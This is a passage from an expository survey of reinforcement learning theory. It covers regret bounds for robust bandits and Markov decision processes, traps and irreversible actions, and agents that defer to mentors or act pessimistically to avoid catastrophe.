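The proof splits each round's loss into two parts. The first is how much the forecast reward exceeds the actual expected reward, which adds up to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds. The second is how much the guaranteed value $V_M$ exceeds the forecast reward. If the average distance of $M$ from the forecast is at most $\varepsilon^2$, this second part is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$. If the distance is $k$ times $\varepsilon^2$, $M$ can have a weight of only $1/k$, so the second part is at most $k\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$.

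Large gaps can't happen often, because the total distance is at most $\beta=T\varepsilon^2$. The excess distances can therefore add at most $T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ to the $T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ that the agent may lose anyway. The last term, $2T\delta$, covers the small chance that one of the two bounds on the forecasts fails.

For example, with two hypotheses, a million rounds, a coefficient of $2\varepsilon$ and a $\delta$ of 0.1 per cent, the three terms are about 11,500, 5,400 and 2,000, so the average regret is at most 0.019 per round. The algorithm requires the number of rounds in advance. If that number isn't available, the algorithm can run in stages, each twice as long as the one before, with similar regret.

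The theorem also covers many infinite classes. If there are finitely many observations, the agent picks a finite list of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within a small distance of one on the list. It then enlarges each credal set on the list by that distance and runs RUE on the enlarged hypotheses. If a hypothesis in the class is true, so is an enlarged one that contains it. This method does not work for hypotheses that fix exact distributions.

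For every $c$ between 0 and 1, there is a claim that the lever succeeds at least a fraction $c$ of the time. Over a million rounds, about 1,600 values of $c$ are enough. With $\delta$ at 1 per cent, the total inaccuracy relative to any true claim is then at most about 26.

### What the coefficient shows about learnability

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of at most order $T^p$, for a fixed $p$ below 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. This condition, power-law learnability, is stricter than requiring average regret to vanish. For example, a regret of $T/\ln T$ meets the weaker requirement but not the stricter one, because its average per round tends to zero more slowly than any negative power of $T$. The average is 0.07 over a million rounds and 0.04 over a trillion.

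The coefficient determines which classes are learnable in the stricter sense. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks. E2D learns the class if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the total inaccuracy and over-optimism of the forecasts grow more slowly than some power of $T$ with exponent below 1. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, as $1/\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ does.

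The theory is less exact about how fast an agent can learn. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the difficulty of forecasting.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | theorem does not apply |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

In the middle row, E2D's regret over a million rounds could be of order 32,000, while the lower bound rules out only regret well below 1,000. The gap arises because the lower bound uses the coefficient at a much smaller $\varepsilon$, here about $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. For hypotheses that fix exact distributions, the two bounds nearly match, and the coefficient gives the best achievable regret up to logarithmic factors in $T$ and in the number of hypotheses (Glasgow and Rakhlin, 2023, *Tight Bounds for γ-Regret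 via the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*).

### Robust linear bandits

Appel and Kosoy apply their theorem to the robust linear bandits that Kosoy introduced in 2024. Each hypothesis in this setting corresponds to a vector with $Z$ coordinates. An arm's credal set consists of the outcome distributions that satisfy $W$ linear equations, whose coefficients depend linearly on that vector.

Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who chooses doses of several drugs for a patient each month. The probabilities of two symptoms depend on the doses and on five unknown numbers specific to the patient. A third symptom is unpredictable, so the hypotheses leave its probability open. In this example, $Z$ is 10 and $W$ is 5.

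Her algorithm, IUCB (Imprecise Upper Confidence Bound), picks a hypothesis by the optimistic rule and repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can narrow the set of plausible hypotheses substantially. In the journal version of 2025, its regret is of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Appel and Kosoy's bound is

$$\Big(1+\frac1S\Big)R\,Z\sqrt{WT}.$$

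The main improvement is reducing the factor $Z^2$ to $Z$, which in the medical example means going from 100 to 10. The new factor also matches the best possible dependence on dimension in ordinary linear bandits.

The parameters $R$ and $S$ describe the geometry of the class. $S$ is small if some credal set barely touches the edge of the space of possible outcomes, so that a slight error in the equations can change the set greatly. $R$ resembles a condition number, the standard measure of how much a system of equations magnifies errors. In ordinary linear bandits, $S$ is 1 and $R$ is at most 2, so neither has a noticeable effect. Kosoy's thesis proves that in the robust case, no power-law bound that omits either parameter can hold for all such classes.

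The restriction to equations also matters. Kosoy reports that in her early attempts, hypotheses that only put an inequality on the expected reward often led to poor regret bounds. In *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits*, an online summary of the thesis, she calls the better behaviour of sets defined by equations one of the surprising features of robust learning. With only a few arms, inequalities don't cause this problem, because standard algorithms for adversarial bandits already have low regret.

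### Tasks with several steps

In the second application, each round is an episode of $L$ steps, in which the agent moves among $N$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions at each step. A hypothesis assigns a credal set over next states and rewards to every step, state and action. This is a robust Markov decision process. To fit it into the framework, Appel and Kosoy treat the agent's whole policy for an episode as a single action and the record of the episode as a single observation. The agent starts afresh in each episode.

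The class of all such hypotheses is too large for RUE, so each hypothesis is replaced by a much simpler one. For each step and state, the simpler hypothesis recommends one action and constrains only the outcome of that action. The constraint is that the reward plus a score for the next state is at least some number on average. If the score is the reward that the agent can still guarantee from the next state, this constraint is all the agent needs to know to secure the guaranteed value. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret relative to the simpler hypothesis implies low regret relative to the original.

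For this class, a modified version of the coefficient is at most of order $\sqrt{LNA}\,\varepsilon$, and total inaccuracy is of order $LN^2$ up to logarithmic factors. The regret theorem then gives a bound of order

$$L\sqrt{N^3AT}.$$

The best earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, was of order $L^2(NA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where one factor of $L$ comes from a different reward scale. With rewards on the same scale and constants ignored, the new bound is lower only after about $N^7A$ episodes, or 20 million for ten states and two actions.

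Neither application comes with a practical algorithm. RUE keeps an account for every hypothesis on its list, and E2D solves a minimization over all actions and a maximization over all hypotheses in every round. Even with ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies for an episode. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in robust Markov decision processes. A polynomial-time algorithm from 2020 achieves this regret in a related game, but the agent has to see the adversary's choices. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for one class of robust linear bandits and suggest that their techniques might extend to robust Markov decision processes.

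## What if trying an action cannot be undone?

So far, every agent could recover from its mistakes. If it pulled a poor lever, it lost a little reward, learned from the result and could pull a better lever in the next round. But some actions cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A trap is a situation from which the agent can no longer reach the best long-run reward, and an agent that learns only by trying may have to enter a trap to recognise it.

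### One move, two possible worlds

Suppose an agent can start with action X or action Y, and nothing it does later affects its rewards. In the X-world, starting with X gives a reward of 1 in every round, and starting with Y gives 0. In the Y-world, the rewards are swapped. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* traces the example to a book by Marcus Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

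No policy does well in both worlds. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent starts with X. Over $T$ rounds, the best policy earns $T$ in either world. The agent earns $pT$ on average in the X-world and $(1-p)T$ in the Y-world, so its regrets are

$$(1-p)\,T \quad\text{and}\quad p\,T.$$

These two regrets add up to $T$ whatever $p$ is, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. An agent that tosses a fair coin has a regret of $T/2$ in both worlds, and an agent that doesn't randomise has a regret of $T$ in one of the two worlds. The regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, so a longer run does not help. The class that contains just these two environments is therefore not learnable.

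Yet this class is as easy to test as any class could be. If the agent starts with X and gets 0, that observation has probability zero in the X-world. Sceptic can bet on it at no cost for any payoff, so one round refutes the X-world at every level. The same holds for the other move and the other world. Every policy therefore refutes the false hypothesis in the first round, but only after the agent has made its first move, which was the only choice that mattered.

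Being able to refute false hypotheses therefore does not guarantee that an agent can learn to act well. It is not always necessary either, since an optimistic agent can have almost no regret without ever refuting false hypotheses about poor arms.

The problem remains when hypotheses use credal sets. An ordinary environment is a partial hypothesis whose credal sets contain one distribution each, and its guaranteed value is the best expected reward. A class of partial hypotheses that includes the X-world and the Y-world is therefore at least as hard to learn as the pair alone. A vaguer hypothesis, under which either move may lead to anything, is true in both worlds, but its guaranteed value is zero.

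### Agents that try everything

An agent might aim for a weaker standard than low regret, such as Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter's asymptotic optimality. This standard compares the agent's policy only with the best policy from its present position, so an agent already in a trap where every policy earns 0 counts as optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous.

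Their main theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, meaning that the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best achievable value. A policy's value is a discounted average of future rewards between 0 and 1. The second, the No Heaven Assumption, is that in the true environment the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the value of receiving maximal reward forever.

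It follows that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, the theorem implies that the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that cannot destroy itself in a dangerous world must have lost much of its power to act.

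To see why, suppose the agent carries out some course of action only five times, although it has endless opportunities. Consider a rival environment that behaves like the true one until the agent carries out that course of action a sixth time, and then gives maximal reward for ever. The agent never makes a sixth attempt, so its record has the same probability in both environments. In the rival, the agent could achieve a value of 1 at every new opportunity, but its value stays clearly below 1. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the rival, which contradicts the first assumption. The same argument works for any other finite number, so the agent must carry out every such course of action infinitely often. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

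Under the dogmatic prior, the agent stays on one policy because of a hell that it never tests. The rival environment has the opposite effect, making the agent abandon every policy because of a heaven that it can never rule out.

A similar theorem covers agents that are optimal only on average over time, if the opportunities recur with positive frequency. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including one based on Thompson sampling, end up the same way even without the No Heaven Assumption.

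The theorem gives no time by which the agent would be destroyed, and losing access to destruction can be harmless, as it is for a chess program. But the argument shows that an agent must try everything again and again to be optimal in every computable environment. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. To survive, an agent has to leave some such questions open or get its evidence from somewhere other than its own trials.

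### An adviser who avoids the traps

One such source is an adviser. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent that can hand over any move to an adviser, who acts in its place while the agent watches. The adviser must be "sane", meaning that it never enters a trap and that in every state it takes an action that is best for the long run with probability above some $\epsilon$. It may otherwise perform poorly. If there are no traps, for example, an adviser that picks actions at random qualifies as long as $\epsilon$ is small enough.

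Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. In the two-world example, a sane adviser starts with X in the X-world and with Y in the Y-world. The agent delegates its first move to the adviser, whose choice refutes one hypothesis without harm. Sceptic can bet on the adviser's choice like any other observation. The agent learns about the action nobody took by assuming that the adviser would have avoided it only for good reason. This assumption is a link between actions, like those discussed earlier, and the agent cannot test it safely. If the adviser does enter traps, the agent may enter them too.

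The general algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling that draws a new hypothesis at the start of each interval. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not discarded. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise it would have to keep delegating to avoid very unlikely dangers.

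The agent delegates only a few times because each delegation is informative. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so watching the adviser reduces its uncertainty by at least a fixed amount on average. With $N$ equally likely hypotheses, the initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$ nats.

Kosoy's theorem covers the limit as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. With the threshold and the interval length adjusted to $\gamma$, the average regret per round is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. The agent's planning horizon is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, so if the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the total number of delegations grows about tenfold and the bound on average regret falls to a tenth.

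The factors in front of these powers are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the regret bound is below its trivial value of 1 only when the horizon exceeds about 27 million rounds, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is as small as 1. The analysis also requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Because the agent acts on hypotheses that have passed a threshold, it has a small chance of discarding the true one and entering a trap.

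### A mentor and a sense of what is similar

In a large world, the agent may never see the same state twice, so it has to decide when a mentor's earlier advice still applies. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent measure how far apart two situations are. In each round it sees a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. They assume local generalization, which is the condition

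$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In words, an action the mentor recommended in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. The agent doesn't see the probabilities and doesn't need to know $L$.

This condition is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to 1. Suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and advice about one section doesn't help in the others. With $L = 1$, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. But an agent that makes only 1,000 queries in a million rounds has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections,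 and about half of those guesses are wrong. Its chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient, because it limits the number of mistakes a suitable learner makes if it sees the mentor's choice after every round. The agent runs a learner that predicts the mentor's action, and occasionally queries the mentor at random to train it. The agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learner makes few mistakes, and each adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the total added risk can go to zero even as the number of rounds grows.

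In the improved version from 2025, the agent's total extra risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithmic and other factors. Ignoring those factors, the agent makes about 32,000 queries in a million rounds when situations are one-dimensional ($n = 1$). With ten dimensions ($n = 10$), it makes more than 500,000, so the mentor makes over half the decisions.

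The later paper also extends the method from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no restarts. Both the regret and the number of queries grow more slowly than $T$. Regret compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state and then acts independently, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap. But the mentor's reward may not be the best possible. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can learn to do much better than its adviser, because it observes the results of its own safe actions.

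### Doing nothing when in doubt

If nobody is available to ask, a safe default action can take the mentor's place. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that this reward is positive in one familiar situation and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance from that situation.

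The agent then has to judge an untried situation by the results in similar ones. It commits only in situations close to the familiar situation, where smoothness limits the possible loss, and stops committing in regions where the results show that committing does harm. Its average regret goes to zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The method gets much slower as the number of dimensions grows.

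Liaw and Plaut also show when such caution fails. Suppose that $L = 1$, that the agent has 1,000 rounds, and that every situation it meets lies at a distance of 1,000. Committing may be worth 1 everywhere, or its value may fall steadily to $-999$ at that distance. Never committing forgoes a total of 1,000 in the first case, while committing even once loses 999 in the second. At this distance, smoothness allows too wide a range of values to help, so the agent faces the two-world problem again.

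### Assuming the worst about what nobody has tried

A mentor can also do all the exploring. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which takes the action that looks best under its current beliefs but lets a mentor act when it expects to learn a lot by watching. The probability that it defers goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. They tested Mentee in a grid of 100 cells, some of which held traps that gave a reward of $-30$ forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, while deferring in about 7 per cent of its steps.

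Mentee explores as safely as its mentor acts, but when it is not exploring, it may take an action nobody has tried because it wrongly believes the action is excellent. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this risk with an agent that judges each policy by its worst case.

The agent selects world-models from most to least probable under its current beliefs until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward under these models. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor would do better in that world than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero.

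As with Mentee, the agent's value comes to match or exceed the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment $\mu$, and the constant $c_E$ is the prior probability of another model, $\mu_E$, divided by $w(\mu)$. The model $\mu_E$ behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

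The proof works because nobody can refute a claim about an untried action. Until $E$ happens, every observation is equally likely under the true environment $\mu$ and under $\mu_E$, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would bring about $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. $\mu_E$ could still drop out if bad luck made the posterior probability of $\mu$ too low. The inverse of that probability behaves like a bettor's capital under every policy, so Ville's inequality limits this risk.

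The dogmatic prior's construction is useful here because Cohen and Hutter's agent gets its experience of new actions from the mentor. The agent has no evidence that an unprecedented action is harmful and does not look for any. It refrains because there is no precedent, so it will also pass up new actions that would have been harmless or very good.

Designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it, but they must trust the mentor not to cause it, and $E$ must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. The agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. If the true environment has a prior probability of 1 per cent and $\mu_E$ is a thousand times less probable, $\beta$ must be above 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Nobody could run this idealized agent with a broad class of models, and the result about its reward holds only in the limit.

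The agent does more than imitate the mentor, though. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, but heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. However high $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

### Accepting the prior's verdict

An agent without a mentor or a safe default can still act on its prior. If it gives the X-world a probability of 0.4 and the Y-world 0.6, it maximizes its expected reward by starting with Y. It then has no regret in the Y-world but loses everything in the X-world. Its prior contains all its evidence about the two moves, and it can't safely observe anything that would improve on that.

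Patience doesn't help such an agent. In the earlier choice between a familiar arm worth 0.5 per round and another worth 0.9 with probability $q$ and 0.1 otherwise, the $q$ that justified a trial fell towards zero as the agent became more patient. Now suppose the agent can never go back after trying the other arm. It should try only if

$$0.9\,q+0.1\,(1-q)>0.5,$$

that is, if $q$ is above 1/2. This threshold is the same for every discount factor. An agent that would test almost any possibility when trials are reversible may leave a 49 per cent chance of permanent improvement untested for ever.

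Even without traps, an agent may find exploration worthwhile early on but not later. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a familiar action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 at first, with a 50 per cent chance of switching permanently to 1 at some unknown round. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give 1, and another trial would lower its expected value to at most 0.46. It never tries the action again, even if the action would have given 1 from round 101 onwards. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring in this way, given what happens to agents that never stop.

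## Which hypotheses can be learned in one life without restarts?

In the two-world problem, one irreversible move makes a class of only two environments unlearnable. But an agent can learn many far larger classes in a single life. The conditions usually assumed restrict how much a past mistake can harm the agent's later performance.

### Getting back to every state

In a bandit, a pull doesn't affect the rewards available in later rounds, so a bad pull loses at most one round's reward. With finitely many levers, every class of bandits is learnable. The agent can pull the lever with the best average so far and try the others in a share of rounds that tends to zero, as in Robbins's scheme.

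In a Markov decision process, an action also affects the agent's future situation. The process is always in one of finitely many states, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The process is communicating if, for every two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with probability 1. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the difficulty of getting around by the diameter,

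$$D=\max_{s\ne s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ E[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi].$$

The diameter of a Markov decision process is the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. It is finite exactly when the process is communicating.

The diameter limits how long it takes, on average, to recover from a mistake. Suppose the wrong first move in the two-world problem leads to a room without rewards, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with probability 1/1,000, while the agent can leave the good room at will. An agent that makes the wrong move notices after one round, needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to the start, and then makes the other move. The diameter is about 1,000, and over a million rounds the mistake reduces the average reward by about 0.001 per round. If the chance of leaving were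 zero, the diameter would be infinite and the room would be a trap.

Jaksch and colleagues call their algorithm UCRL2. It applies the optimistic rule to all the processes that fit the data so far, and plans again only when it has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of new plans in $T$ steps is therefore at most of order $SA\ln T$. This matters because after each change of plan, the agent may need up to about $D$ steps to reach the states where the new plan pays off. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm's regret is at most

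$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\ln(T/\delta)},$$

so average regret goes to zero. The agent doesn't need to know the diameter. With five states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the bound falls below the trivial value of 1 per step only after about 125 million steps.

A rough calculation suggests that the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Regret for a bandit with $B$ arms is of order $\sqrt{BT}$, and here the agent has to learn about $SA$ combinations of state and action, where each trial may take up to $D$ steps. Jaksch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below 0.015 times this amount if there are at least ten states and ten actions and both the diameter and the run are long enough. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) presents UCRL-V, an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic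 factors.

These results show that average regret goes to zero in every communicating process, but the time this takes has no upper bound across processes. If the chance of leaving the bad room is one in a billion each round, an agent that starts there and has a million rounds will almost certainly spend them all in that room.

The number of steps is also a crude measure of lost reward. Suppose the bad room gives 0.99 per round and the good one gives 1. Leaving still takes about 1,000 rounds, but the detour loses only about 10 units of reward. *REGAL* (2012) replaces the diameter with the largest difference the starting state can make to an optimal agent's long-run total reward. It also allows states that the agent is certain to leave for good whatever it does. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the bound requires the agent to know an upper limit on the new quantity. Without one, the factor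 $S$ in the bound grows to $S^{3/2}$.

### Environments that depend on the whole past

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) drops the assumption that there are finitely many states. The next observation may depend on the entire history, and no situation has to recur. The agent doesn't need to return to an earlier situation if it can get back to the same level of reward.

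They call an environment recoverable if, after any history that can occur, some policy still achieves the best long-run average reward. (The average here is an upper limit, the highest level to which the running average keeps returning.) Their stronger condition, value-stability, also requires recovery to be fast. Let $R^*_{k,n}$ be the reward that an agent which has acted optimally from the start can expect from round $k$ to round $k+n$. An environment is value-stable if, after every history up to round $k$, there is a policy whose reward $R_{k,n}$ over the same rounds satisfies

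$$P\big(R^*_{k,n}-R_{k,n}>d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon).$$

For every $\varepsilon>0$, the ratio of the loss $d(k,\varepsilon)$ to $k$ must tend to zero as $k$ grows, and the probabilities $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ must have a finite sum over $n$. Neither may depend on what the agent did in the first $k$ rounds. So an agent that makes mistakes for $k$ rounds and then learns which hypothesis is true can keep up with one that made no mistakes, apart from a loss much smaller than $k$ and small random deviations.

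Every communicating process with finitely many states is value-stable. So is any passive prediction task, because a predictor that learns the truth can be right from then on. Another of Ryabko and Hutter's examples is an endless row of levers, where the agent can pull the lever in front of it, move one place up the row, or move down. If moving down takes the agent straight back to the first lever, the environment is value-stable whatever the levers' success rates. If it takes the agent down only one place, the environment is still recoverable but may not be value-stable. For example, if only the first lever gives a reward, an agent that has moved up the row for 1,000 rounds needs another 1,000 to get back.

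Their main theorem is that for every countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy's average reward converges, with probability 1, to the best achievable in whichever environment is true. The policy acts on a working hypothesis most of the time. Occasionally it tries a rival hypothesis that predicts a higher average reward, and each new attempt runs longer than the last. It ends an attempt early if the reward falls short of the rival's prediction by more than the rival's $d$ plus a small tolerance. Since $d(k,\varepsilon)$ is a vanishing share of $k$, these attempts don't lower the long-run average.

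The policy excludes environments by a form of the betting test. Let $\xi$ be a weighted average of all the environments in the class. The policy excludes an environment $\nu$ when $\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, the ratio of the probabilities that $\nu$ and $\xi$ give to the record $h$, falls below a threshold $\alpha$. The inverse of this ratio is the capital of a Sceptic who bets against $\nu$ using $\xi$, so the exclusion is a refutation at level $\alpha$. Whenever the policy drops its working hypothesis, it halves $\alpha$, which can readmit a true environment that it had excluded by chance.

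### Why slow recovery is not enough

Ryabko and Hutter show with a counterexample that recoverability alone is not enough. The agent has two actions, $a$ and $b$. In the plain environment, $a$ always gives 1 and $b$ always gives 0. There is also a bonus environment for every positive integer $s$, where $a$ still gives 1, but $b$ gives 2 if the agent has taken $a$ at least $s$ times and its longest unbroken run of $b$ exceeds the total number of times it has taken $a$. Otherwise $b$ gives 0.

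All these environments are recoverable. For example, after taking $a$ 1,000 times in bonus environment 500, the agent can unlock the bonus with 1,001 rounds of $b$ and then collect 2 per round for ever.

Now suppose the plain environment is the true one. The agent can never rule out all the bonus environments, because $s$ may be larger than the number of times it has taken $a$. To get the best average in all of them, it has to keep testing for the bonus. At the end of each successful test, it must have taken $b$ more often than $a$ over its whole life, so its average reward is below 1/2. Always taking $a$ would have given it an average of 1. So no policy achieves the best long-run average in every environment of the class.

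Ryabko and Hutter prove a weaker result for countable classes of recoverable environments, which is that some policy's average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best again and again, though it may fall far below in between. In the counterexample, the agent can let its average climb back towards 1 before each new test.

Value-stability is not necessary for learnability. The class of bonus environments is learnable, although none of them is value-stable. An agent that knows the plain environment is not the true one can run longer and longer tests until it finds the bonus, and then collect 2 per round forever. Adding the plain environment, which is value-stable, makes the class unlearnable for an agent with no end date. Learnability in this sense therefore cannot be checked one environment at a time.

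The restriction to countable classes also matters, because an uncountable class of value-stable environments may not be learnable. Suppose each environment is an infinite sequence of bits, and the agent gets 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Every such environment is value-stable, but every deterministic policy gets every bit wrong on some sequence. Other uncountable classes are learnable, such as the communicating processes with given numbers of states and actions. Ryabko and Hutter leave open what distinguishes the learnable uncountable classes from the rest.

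They also offer a weaker target for environments with traps. The worst-case optimal value is the highest average reward that the agent can still achieve whatever has happened so far. If every environment in a countable class satisfies a version of value-stability defined with this value, a single policy achieves at least the worst-case optimal value in each of them. For example, if the worst trap lowers the best achievable average from 1 to 0.8, the policy guarantees an average of at least 0.8. In the two-world problem the worst-case optimal value is 0, so the guarantee is trivial.

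### Agents that know how long they have

The counterexample depends on the agent having no end date. An agent that knows it has $T$ rounds can test for the bonus once, early on, when testing gives up little reward. It takes $a$ about $\sqrt T$ times, then takes $b$ consecutively, one more time than it took $a$, and stays with $b$ if it finds the bonus. With a million rounds, the test loses about 1,000 units of reward in the plain environment and finds the bonus in every bonus environment with $s$ up to 1,000. In each fixed environment, average regret goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the class is learnable if the learning rule may depend on $T$.

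Running the rule in stages of doubling length does not remove this dependence here, because every $a$ in an earlier stage makes the next test longer.

By a general theorem, a countable class is learnable by rules that may depend on the number of rounds $T$ if every finite subset of it is. For the proof, we list the hypotheses in some order. For every $n$, some rule learns the first $n$. Given $T$ rounds, the agent uses the rule for the largest $n$, up to $T$, whose average regret over those rounds is below $1/n$ under each of the first $n$ hypotheses. This $n$ grows without limit as $T$ grows, so every hypothesis is eventually among the first $n$, and average regret under it goes to zero. The same proof works for partial hypotheses. It does not show how large $T$ must be before a hypothesis late in the list is included.

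### Acting optimally from now on

Regret and asymptotic optimality treat traps differently because regret includes past losses, while asymptotic optimality depends only on future reward. Versions of asymptotic optimality also differ in how often the agent may still make mistakes. In the table, the gap is the discounted future reward of the best policy from the present history minus that of the agent's own policy.

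| Standard | Requirement | Later blunders | Agent in a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing average regret | Reward per round catches up with the best policy's | Allowed in a vanishing share of rounds | Fails |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap goes to zero with probability 1 | Must die out | Can pass |
| Asymptotic optimality in mean | The expected gap goes to zero | Allowed with vanishing probability | Can pass |
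| Weak asymptotic optimality | The gap's average over time goes to zero | Allowed in a vanishing share of rounds | Can pass |

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, study the strong and weak standards for the class of all deterministic computable environments. If the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy meets the strong standard in this class. To meet it, a policy would eventually have to stop trying long runs of apparently bad actions, but some environment in the class gives a large reward for exactly such a run.

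An agent can meet the weak standard with an ordinary discount factor. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts on the first environment in its list that fits the record. In round $k$, it also has probability $1/k$ of starting a burst of random actions, whose length grows logarithmically with $k$. The bursts have to get longer because a reward may depend on a sequence of actions of any length. This agent can't be run because finding the first environment that fits is not computable. No computable deterministic policy can meet the weak standard either, because a computable environment can simulate the policy and reward only actions the policy would not take.

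Far-sighted agents may fail even the weak standard. If the discount weight of round $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. The agent then cares about rewards that it can unlock only by taking bad actions for as long as it has already lived. Testing for such rewards regularly would take up a fixed share of its time.

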